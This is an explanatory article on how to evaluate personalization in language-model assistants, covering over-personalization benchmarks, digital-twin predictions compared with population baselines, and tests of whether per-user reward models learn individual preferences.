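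An assistant can also over-personalize by leaving things out. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 personas. They pooled the suggestions for each request, marked the ones that would be useful to each persona, and counted how many of these the personalized answers contained. Across 13 models, this narrowing of useful options was on average 41.7% worse with personal information than without it. A judge who checked only for unwanted preferences would not notice if an assistant left the direct train out of Ruth's options for Vienna.

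### Who decides that a preference doesn't belong

All of these scores depend on someone's judgment about when a preference should apply. For BenchPreS, three of the paper's authors labelled the cases independently. All three agreed on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, and the team dropped the rest. The team had already removed 10 of the 49 original contexts, including one about negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. The labels are therefore useful for catching clear mistakes like the comedian's rental history, but much less useful for measuring how models handle cases on which reasonable people disagree.

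*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval and labels whether a model should ignore a preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For example, a model should ignore a taste for music with a strong rhythm when the user wants something to fall asleep to. People who hadn't seen the labels matched 98% to 100% of the "support" and "dominate" labels but only 86% of the "ignore" labels.

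The four models that Feng and colleagues tested matched only 6% to 38% of the "ignore" labels, a gap far too large for doubtful labels to explain. Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but this trend is doubtful because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score on single preferences.

Lu and colleagues reworded situations in 107 of 200 pairs from PairPref, then had two people check all 200. In 99.25% of the situations, the two agreed on whether the preference applied. Both supported the original labels in all 93 unchanged pairs and in 87 of the 107 reworded pairs. They agreed much less about what the assistant should do, and picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in 62% of the situations.

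In one PairPref example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. According to the label, the assistant should set the preference aside. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, getting something to eat and walking to another café, which the judge marked as a failure. But such a user might well prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn.

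Choosing for someone else raises a similar problem. Suppose Ruth, a vegetarian, wants a restaurant for her father's birthday, and he loves schnitzel. She might happily take him to a schnitzel house, or she might refuse to pay for meat. Even if all the annotators agreed on which she would do, they could be wrong.

The best evidence from users themselves comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on their personal memories. The table breaks down their preferences by what the prompt told the model to do with the memories.

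| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Over-personalization bothers users as well as annotators, but how much depends on which model writes the answer. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers had selected the queries where memories changed the answer most, so these figures probably don't describe everyday use.

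A language model that judged the answers with access to the memories predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the answers with memories substantially more often than the users did. A developer who relies on such a judge to compare answers will probably end up with an assistant that brings up personal details too often.

Users' own judgments are also an imperfect standard. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer as before in only 68% of 75 comparisons. So a tester should check that Ruth's answers are stable for both Linz and Vienna before using the two trips as a pair.

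## Predicting a person and predicting the average person

An assistant that correctly predicts Ruth's choice of the direct train to Vienna may only be predicting what most people would choose. To find out whether her history helped, a tester needs a population baseline, a prediction that is the same for every user, such as the average answer to a question.

Most of the evidence comes from digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on a description called a persona. The persona might be a few demographic facts, a set of earlier survey answers or the transcript of an interview. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none reported how well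 the average answer would have predicted those answers.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues split each answer in three steps:

1. They separate the average answer to the question, which they call the item mean, from the person's deviation from it.
2. They divide the deviation into the person-specific signal, which reappears when the person answers the same question again, and noise, which doesn't.
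3. They divide the person-specific signal into a general part, which is the person's average deviation across all the questions, and a question-specific part, which is whatever remains.

In symbols, person $p$'s answer to question $i$ is

$$z_{pi} = m_i + g_p + q_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $m_i$ is the item mean, $g_p$ the general part, $q_{pi}$ the question-specific part and $e_{pi}$ the noise.

Suppose Ruth and two other invented people, Omar and Ines, rate two things from 0 to 100: a cheap train with two changes, and a bed in a shared hostel room. They rate both again a month later.

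| Person | Question | Two answers | Item mean | Person-specific signal | General part | Question-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Cheap train | 84, 76 | 60 | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| Ruth | Hostel | 18, 22 | 30 | −10 | +5 | −15 |
| Omar | Cheap train | 48, 52 | 60 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Omar | Hostel | 24, 16 | 30 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ines | Cheap train | 48, 52 | 60 | −10 | +5 | −15 |
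| Ines | Hostel | 48, 52 | 30 | +20 | +5 | +15 |

Ruth's ratings of the cheap train average 80, which is 20 above the item mean. Each rating differs from 80 by 4 points, and that difference is noise. Her ratings of the hostel average 10 below the item mean. The average of +20 and −10 is +5, so in general she gives slightly higher ratings than the others. Subtracting that 5 leaves +15 for the train and −15 for the hostel. In practice, averages of only two answers would still contain some noise. Ahn and colleagues therefore estimate how much each part contributes to the variation in a whole dataset, rather than calculating the parts for each person.

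Suppose a model predicts the item mean for everyone, 60 for the train and 30 for the hostel. Its predictions differ from the first set of answers by 14 points on average, so its accuracy is 86 out of 100. The three people's second answers differ from their first by 5.3 points on average, so their accuracy is 94.7. The model is therefore 91% as accurate as the people themselves, even though it makes the same predictions for all three.

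To remove this advantage, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions ($\hat{z}_{pi}$) and calculate the squared correlation between the results. They call this the de-meaned $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{dm}} = \text{Corr}^2(z_{pi} - m_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - m_i)$$

A model that always predicts the item mean predicts a deviation of zero for everyone, so it explains none of the differences between people. The measure is lenient in that a model that predicted every deviation in the right direction but at a tenth of its actual size would still score 100%.

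### How much the twins captured

Ahn and colleagues scored digital twins from four public datasets. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The Megastudy drew on the same pool of people and tested their twins on new studies. ANES is an American election survey, and SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The definition of accuracy varies across datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

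| Dataset | Language model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline beat the language model in all four datasets. It had an advantage because the item mean comes from other people's answers to the same question, and the twins weren't given those answers. A researcher with a new question has no such answers and can't use this baseline. But the comparison shows that an accuracy in the seventies is no evidence that a twin captures anything about its person.

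Part of what the twins missed is noise, which no model could predict. To find out how much, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. If $s$ is the person-specific signal and $e$ the noise, the two sets of deviations have only $s$ in common, so the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

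The correlation was 0.612, which means that 61.2% of the variation in deviations is stable. This is the consistency ceiling, the highest de-meaned $R^2$ that any predictor could reach, and the twins reached about 9% of it. A person's own earlier answer would have a de-meaned $R^2$ of only 0.612², or about 37%, because that answer also contains noise.

Of the 61.2 points of person-specific signal, 54.8 were question-specific and 6.4 were general. The twins recovered about a third of the general part and a tenth of the question-specific part. The participants' own earlier answers recovered 88% of the general part and 58% of the question-specific part.

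Other facts about a person can help predict the question-specific part, because the general part only captures whether someone tends to give higher or lower answers than other people. If a socialist supports five policies and opposes five others, her deviations roughly cancel out, and her politics end up in the question-specific part. Anyone who knew her views on nine of the policies could still make a good guess about the tenth.

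The twins' results fit this reading. On ten questions about participants' support for various policies, the question-specific signal the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variation in deviations. On 29 questions from other tasks, it made up only 0.4%, although both sets contained plenty of signal to recover. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lacked the relevant information about those 29 questions or the model failed to use it. Either way, Ruth's history probably helps more with a new question if it contains something related to that question than if it is merely long.

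### Shuffling the people

The Megastudy's 4.44% is small, but chance doesn't explain it. Ahn and colleagues ran a shuffle test, randomly reassigning the predictions among the participants in each study so that predictions made for one person were scored against another person's answers. Over 10,000 repetitions, the de-meaned $R^2$ never rose above 0.036%, so the twins' predictions contained information about the people they were made for. Shuffling would not have changed the score of a model that predicted the item mean for everyone. The same test works for preference pairs.

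A model can pass a shuffle test with little information about anyone as an individual. If a twin's only input is that someone is a 70-year-old Republican, its predictions should still fit that person better than they fit a random stranger. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts, and 4.44% with the person's full record of personality measures, cognitive tasks and economic preferences. Demographic facts alone therefore gave about half the $R^2$ of the full record. A stricter test would shuffle predictions only among people of similar age, sex and politics.

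Changing the model didn't help. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two others scored between 2.19% and 3.44%. But the records contained more information than the twins used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model that learned from other participants how the same records relate to each answer. It scored 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. Like the item-mean baseline, it had an advantage over the twins because it used other people's answers to the question.

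Fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary more like human answers but fit the individuals less well. In the Megastudy, the untuned twins' answers to a typical question were only 63% as spread out as the human answers. After developers fine-tuned the model on participants' earlier answers, the figure was 93%, but the question-specific signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. A similar comparison in Twin-2K-500 showed a fall from 5.7 to 0.5. A model can produce more varied answers by predicting the wrong differences between people, and a tester who checks only the spread won't notice.

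The gains from fine-tuning also did not carry over to new situations. One version of the SocSci210 model had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 7.57% on the 170 studies used to train it and 0.73% on the 40 held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, scored 1.77% on the held-out studies.

### The 85% figure

Some well-known results look less impressive next to a population baseline. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o to create a digital twin of each person. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the much-quoted 85%. Twins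 that had only demographic facts reached 71% on the same scale, so most of the 85% didn't depend on the interviews.

A revised version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds the missing baseline of predicting the most common answer to each question. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that baseline's accuracy $b$ and the participants' own consistency $c$ each method closes. For a method with accuracy $a$, this is $(a - b)/(c - b)$.

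| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A prediction that ignores the person already reaches three quarters of the participants' own consistency, so the 85% figure makes the result look better than it is. But closing half to two thirds of the remaining gap is still a success, and much better than the Megastudy would lead one to expect.

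Park and colleagues also compared the twins of 200 participants with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time. They also agreed with their person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic stereotype of that person.

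The newer model may explain part of the difference from the Megastudy, but the twins also had more relevant information. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The added survey data included answers to other General Social Survey questions. Some of the twins' success was therefore closer to recall than to inference.

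The same twins were no better than the sample mean at predicting participants' choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sample mean had an average error of 0.28, and all five kinds of twin had errors between 0.27 and 0.29. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Ruth's decision about spending €86 on her father's comfort is arguably more like these games than like a question about attitudes.

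Fine-tuned models had lower errors in the games, 0.24 to 0.25, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer for everyone can have a lower average absolute error than the sample mean, because the constant that minimizes this error is the median. Tests that score models by absolute error should therefore include the median as a baseline.

### Two more results to reread

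*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites the Twin-2K-500 developers' reported accuracy of 71.7% for their twins, about 88% of the participants' own consistency. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this evaluation, the twins reached 89% and the item mean (the average answer to each question) reached 93%.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the test with other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. For each question, they also correlated the twins' answers with those of the people they represented. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across the questions that one person had answered were much higher, but a model can achieve that by giving high answers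 to the questions that get high answers from everybody. In another experiment, the part of a person's record most relevant to personality was nearly as useful for predicting personality as the whole record.

The other result is about values. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death." They gave a model up to 200 statements that a person had endorsed and asked it to choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people from around the world.

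| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Majority among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 74.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.8% without information about the person to 63.5% with 200 of their statements, which was still slightly worse than always giving the world's most common answer. Without the statements, GPT-4o was a poor judge of what most people would say, so its score isn't a good population baseline. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing how survey respondents answer in general, rather than from learning about the person. Giving GPT-4o a stranger's 200 statements would show how much.

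The last two rows of the table show that the statements did contain plenty of information about the person. Like the majority vote, both methods learned from other respondents' answers to the same questions, but they scored about nine points or more above it. GPT-4o is an old model, so its score is mainly of historical interest, but the majority vote is still the baseline that a personalized model should beat.

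The overall average also combines very different results for different topics. On religious values, the 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73%, while on economic values it stayed at 58%. The survey had only 214 questions left after Jiang and colleagues set aside the 39 for testing, so the 200 statements nearly always included other statements about religion. Related information helped again, but predicting someone's religious values from their other statements about religion is a much smaller step than predicting their choice of train from their views on the afterlife.

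### People far from the average

A prediction close to the average is roughly right for most people, so a good overall score can hide large errors for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors by asking four language models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on the user's posts. It then compared the resulting scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the user's real scores.

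When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the scores of a large earlier sample. But its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so we would expect these errors if GPT-4 gave nearly everyone a high score. Two of the smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

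Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by 41% more on average than predicting the mean. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore had good reason to also compare against the population mean and the models' answers without posts.

Giving the models more of a user's posts didn't reliably reduce their errors. When GPT-4 received the user's real trait scores instead of posts, it did better than the baselines for extraversion and neuroticism, even among users at either end of the scale. Much of its difficulty with those traits therefore seems to come from inferring personality from posts.

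GPT-4 and the three small open models are well behind current ones. Park and colleagues' twins, built with Claude Opus 5.5 from both interviews and surveys, had an average personality error of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the sample mean and 0.30 for the participants' own answers when retested. The pull towards the average was weaker but remained. The twins' answers to the General Social Survey were 87% as spread out as the participants' answers, compared with 70% for twins given only demographic facts.

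### When the average is good enough

Some uses don't require predicting individuals. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study estimating a population's average answer needs only accurate item means. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator built for this kind of purpose that uses no interviews or individual training records. On held-out questions from survey families it had trained on, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when using the national figure instead. It would make little sense to fault such a system for failing to predict an individual's answers.

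Researchers still have to show that a model predicts averages accurately. Park and colleagues' best twins overestimated the effects of experimental treatments by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked the effects of the five experiments well. A researcher who used these estimates to choose a sample size would recruit too few people.

Individual differences can also matter to researchers who care only about the average. Suppose a researcher wants to survey fewer people and use twins to make up for the rest. A small human sample can correct the twins' average error, but the saving depends on how well the twins predict which people differ from the average. If the correlation between twins and people on a question is $\rho$, then even with unlimited twins, $n$ human answers are worth at most

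$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

answers without twins. In the Megastudy, the average correlation was about 0.2, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960. Wang and colleagues reached a similar verdict after reconstructing 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about who differed from them.

The defence is more appealing for a personal assistant, because Ruth wants a suitable train and has no reason to care whether the assistant found it by understanding her or people in general. The average is also a sensible starting point for a new user. But a developer who collects a year of someone's messages implicitly promises more than a prediction based on the average person. If the average accounts for all of the assistant's accuracy, Ruth could delete her history and get the same recommendations.

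## Whether per-user reward models learn anything about the user

Some reward models store everything they have learned about a user in a few numbers, which makes it easy to test whether the user's history matters. A tester can set those numbers to zero or replace them with another user's, then check whether the model gets worse at predicting the original user's choices. Eldagla and colleagues did both in November 2026, and the predictions barely changed on two datasets of real people's choices.

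### Shared directions and personal weights

A single reward model for all users works poorly when they want opposite things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A model trained on both users' choices assigns roughly the same reward to both kinds of answer, which helps neither user.

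Low-rank reward models deal with this without training a whole model for each user. They start from a frozen model's embedding $e(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In LoRe, it is a list of 4,096 numbers. A reward direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score. All users share the same $K$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$, and each user $u$ has a vector of $K$ weights, $w_u$:

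$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V w_u$$

Suppose a model has two directions, one for cheapness and one for comfort. The cheap train to Vienna scores 3 for cheapness and 1 for comfort, and the direct train scores 1 and 4. If Ruth's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the cheap train gets a reward of 2.6 and the direct train 1.6. For someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the cheap train gets 1.6 and the direct train 3.1. In practice, the directions are learned in training and rarely have such a clear meaning.

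*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats this design as standard. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called PReF.

LoRe requires every weight to be zero or more and the weights to add up to 1. It can therefore give cheapness very little weight for Ruth, but it can't give cheapness a negative weight for someone who distrusts bargains. Representing that person's taste would require a second direction that points the opposite way. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with conflicting tastes, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly with one direction, about the same as guessing, and 89% with two.

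Their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), allows negative weights and reached 89% with one direction. It also splits each user's weights into a shared part $\bar{w}$ and a personal part $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

If the shared weights are 0.5 and 0.5, Ruth's personal part is +0.3 for cheapness and −0.3 for comfort. Without that part, the cheap train would score 2.0 and the direct train 2.5, so the model would predict the wrong ticket for her usual trips. During training, separate penalties keep both parts small, so the model moves away from the shared weights only if a user's choices provide enough evidence for doing so.

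### How to check the personal part

A per-user reward model can beat an off-the-shelf one by learning what a particular group of raters likes, so beating it isn't evidence of personalization. Eldagla and colleagues therefore score each user's held-out pairs separately with a direction fitted to that user, one fitted to a random other user, and one fitted to everybody.

Comparing Ruth's direction with a stranger's works like the shuffle test on surveys. Comparing it with the shared direction is a harder test, because a direction fitted to a few choices is noisier than the shared one and can perform worse even when it contains real information about Ruth.

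They also set each user's personal part to zero after training and measured how much accuracy fell. In another test, they froze everything the model had learned from 140 users and fitted only a personal part for each of 60 new users.

If all of these tests find nothing, either the users have no distinctive preferences or the method can't detect them. To tell these apart, a tester can plant an artificial preference in the data and see whether the method recovers it.

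### What happened with real people's choices

Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by about 15,000 people in five countries. They selected 200 users from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median user had 225 pairs. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user.

On both datasets, a user's own direction did about as well as another user's. On Community Alignment, RBD got about 67% of held-out pairs right, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting the personal parts to zero changed this by only 0.07 percentage points, so the improvement came from the shared part. Removing the penalty on the personal parts didn't help, and neither did looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs.

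For the 60 new users, the shared direction alone scored 66.6%. Adding a personal part fitted to five of the user's choices gave 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 choices gave 66.1%. Neither personalized version scored higher than the shared direction alone, though the differences are small and partly noise.

The shared direction captured preferences that the raters had in common. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two groups, a direction fitted to one group predicted the other group's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own direction. A developer who compared this model only with the pretrained one would see a gain of about three points on new users and could easily mistake it for personalization.

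Even this shared preference didn't carry over to a different dataset. The direction learned on PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%.

### Overfitting to a user's pairs

LoRe did worse than both RBD and the pretrained model on Community Alignment. LoRe got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only 61% of the test pairs. RBD got 72.5% of its training pairs right and 67% of the test pairs.

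A model that explains 99.5% of people's choices has almost certainly learned some accidental patterns, like Ruth's early departures. LoRe has plenty of room to learn them, since its eight directions of 4,096 numbers each give it about 33,000 numbers to adjust, more than the roughly 27,000 training pairs. LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model with one direction, but fell further behind as the number of directions grew.

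RBD can use just as many directions as LoRe, so its penalties on large weights probably made the difference. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its optional penalty, which matches the objective in the original paper. The LoRe result therefore suggests that fitting many directions without a penalty is risky, but it isn't evidence against low-rank models in general. Training accuracy is easy to report, and a large gap between it and test accuracy would reveal this overfitting.

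LoRe's published results were much better. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for both seen and unseen users, while a single reward model for everybody scored 64.0% for seen users and 61.0% for unseen users. The reported gain came from an average of fewer than four examples per user. But the LoRe team said the bug that put brackets around rejected responses had affected these figures. Eldagla and colleagues found a second mistake in the released code. It used part of an unrelated internal layer as the pretrained model's scoring direction, so the baseline was wrong too.

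### Recovering a planted preference

In one of two tests with planted preferences, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users who each liked some qualities in an answer, such as confidence, and disliked others. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. On one split of the data, a single scoring rule for everybody got 52% of the pairs right, another user's direction got 58%, and the user's own direction got 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points.

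They then planted a preference in PRISM itself by choosing a direction, removing any preference people's choices showed along it, and adding an artificial one that pointed one way for some users and the opposite way for the rest. RBD's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. A user's own direction scored 88%, compared with 57% for the shared one.

This rules out the simplest explanations for the null result, that the code doesn't work or that PRISM has too little data per user to find anything. But the planted preferences were very easy to find. The weaker of the two strengths tested on PRISM was half the typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and the other was eight times stronger. The simulated users also fell into two opposing camps, so the model only had to identify each user's camp. They chose with perfect consistency, and the test left out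 pairs they were nearly indifferent about.

Both tests also planted the kind of preference that RBD can represent. The simulated users' choices came from a formula applied to the embeddings, and the PRISM signal went directly into the embeddings, so neither test can show whether the embeddings capture the qualities that real people disagree about. Even under these conditions, RBD assigned about half of the simulated users to someone else's direction in a matching test.

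### Studies that report gains

PReF's gains were measured mostly on simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use PRISM's original choices because PReF needs several people's judgments of each pair of responses, and PRISM's participants rarely judged the same ones. So they had GPT-4o simulate the participants from what those people had written about themselves. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF was 10% to 15% better than a shared reward model at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses. PReF can therefore find the preferences GPT-4o simulates from a profile, but real participants may be much less consistent.

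Another test of PReF had 28 volunteers each pick the answer they preferred in 30 pairs. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it revised to suit the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the revised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

That is evidence that people liked the revised answers, but an answer revised for one volunteer may have suited most of the others equally well. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so many may have shared a taste for, say, concise answers. Shenfeld and colleagues could have checked this by also showing each volunteer some answers revised for someone else.

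In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace the weights with text. Their reward model reads a few of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current question, and scores the answers against them. They tested it on comparisons that earlier researchers had selected as good candidates for personalization. These came from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models.

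| Method, using an 8-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with a written persona | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, using only eight similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings plus eight similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM beat the shared reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Unlike the shared model, P-GenRM has access to the user's history, but it also reasons in writing before it scores, which it learned to do from examples written by OpenAI's o3. Some of the gain could come from that reasoning rather than the user's history. Running P-GenRM with a random stranger's history would show how much.

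The fourth row is the closest these studies came to this control. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. Similar users should share some of the user's tastes, so this is the studies' best evidence that a reward model learned something about an individual. But a user's past choices may come from the same conversation as the test question, or concern the same topic, which could raise accuracy without revealing anything about the user's tastes.

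Accuracy also changed oddly as the model received more of a user's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. If the model were learning a person's tastes, accuracy would more plausibly rise gradually than jump by eight points and then stop. The test had only 131 users, so some of the jump may be chance.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the other personalized methods they tested on PRISM are more consistent with the null result. Adding a written persona lowered accuracy slightly, and three older personalized reward models scored 57% to 58%, well below the shared reward model.

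This table lists which controls each study reported.

| Study | Whose choices | Shared model | Another user's data | Planted or simulated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Real and simulated users | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, main tests | Simulated users | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers | Real users | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real users | Yes | Similar users only | No |
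| Eldagla and colleagues | Real and simulated users | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Adding a raw profile

Giving a reward model more information about the user can make it worse. In Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues gave off-the-shelf reward models up to ten of the user's past questions, each with an explanation of what the user had wanted to know. The models were less accurate with this profile than without it.

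Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar format, since these models learned to score answers to a prompt with no profile attached. They then trained a second model to turn the profile and the current question into a list of criteria. Giving the reward models this list instead of the raw profile recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. But some of the criteria may suit anyone who asks that question. To find out whether the profile contributed anything, Ma and colleagues would need to generate the criteria from the question alone or from another user's profile.

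Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without user profiles and tested them in three subject areas. The profile improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of model type and subject area when the base model had 8 billion parameters, but in only five when it had 3 billion.

Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time when given each user's actual criteria, so the difficulty is in working out those criteria from the user's history. The history may not contain enough information, because the criteria describe what the user wanted from an answer to one particular question. The benchmark has only one test question per user, so it can't show whether a model has learned a lasting preference.

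### Possible reasons for the null result

Too little data per user is a plausible explanation for PRISM, but a less convincing one for Community Alignment, where even users with more than 250 pairs gained nothing. The simulated users averaged 240 pairs each, which was plenty. Real choices are noisier, so real users might need far more, but an assistant that needs thousands of comparisons to learn Ruth's tastes wouldn't be much use to her.

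Weak disagreement between users probably does more than scarce data to explain why per-user reward models gain so little. Dong and colleagues compared personalization methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using choices by the five most active annotators. Data wasn't scarce, since annotators in this dataset have about 4,000 pairs each on average, according to Bose and colleagues. Nearly all the methods did about as well as a shared reward model. The majority's choice matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time. If people repeat their own choices at most 90% of the time, as Dong and colleagues suggest, personalization could add at most three to nine percentage points to the accuracy of a model that predicted the majority perfectly. The gains were largest on a simulated dataset built so that users disagreed about almost everything.

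Shopping is a useful contrast because people's purchases differ so much. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), a model that used each shopper's history put the right beauty product in its top ten 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% when everyone was shown the same ranking. For sports products, the figures were 3.8% and 1.9%. People probably disagree much less about two competent answers to the same question than about which shampoo or running shoes to buy. The Community Alignment sample may also understate disagreement, since it included only choices made in English.

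These two explanations suggest that a small personal signal could still exist. Kirk and colleagues found a small gain from individual tuning in PRISM-X, and Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't show that individual preferences are absent.

The last explanation is that people's preferences don't fit a fixed set of weights. Ruth wants cheap trains when she travels alone and direct trains when she travels with her father. A single weight for cheapness would average over the two situations. A low-rank model could represent her rule if one of its directions corresponded to "cheap when travelling alone," but the embeddings would have to encode that combination, and enough users would have to share the rule for the model to learn it.

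P-GenRM avoids this limit by writing new criteria for each question. On PRISM, o3 scored 63.9% with this approach and 58.5% with a fixed description of the user. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because P-GenRM's prompt also included preferences the user had stated. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also takes the user's history as text. Its small ranking model has no weights fitted to individual users, but it matched six personalized reward models, including LoRe and PReF. The ranking model learned to pick answers worded like the user's own writing, so its success may not extend to other preferences.

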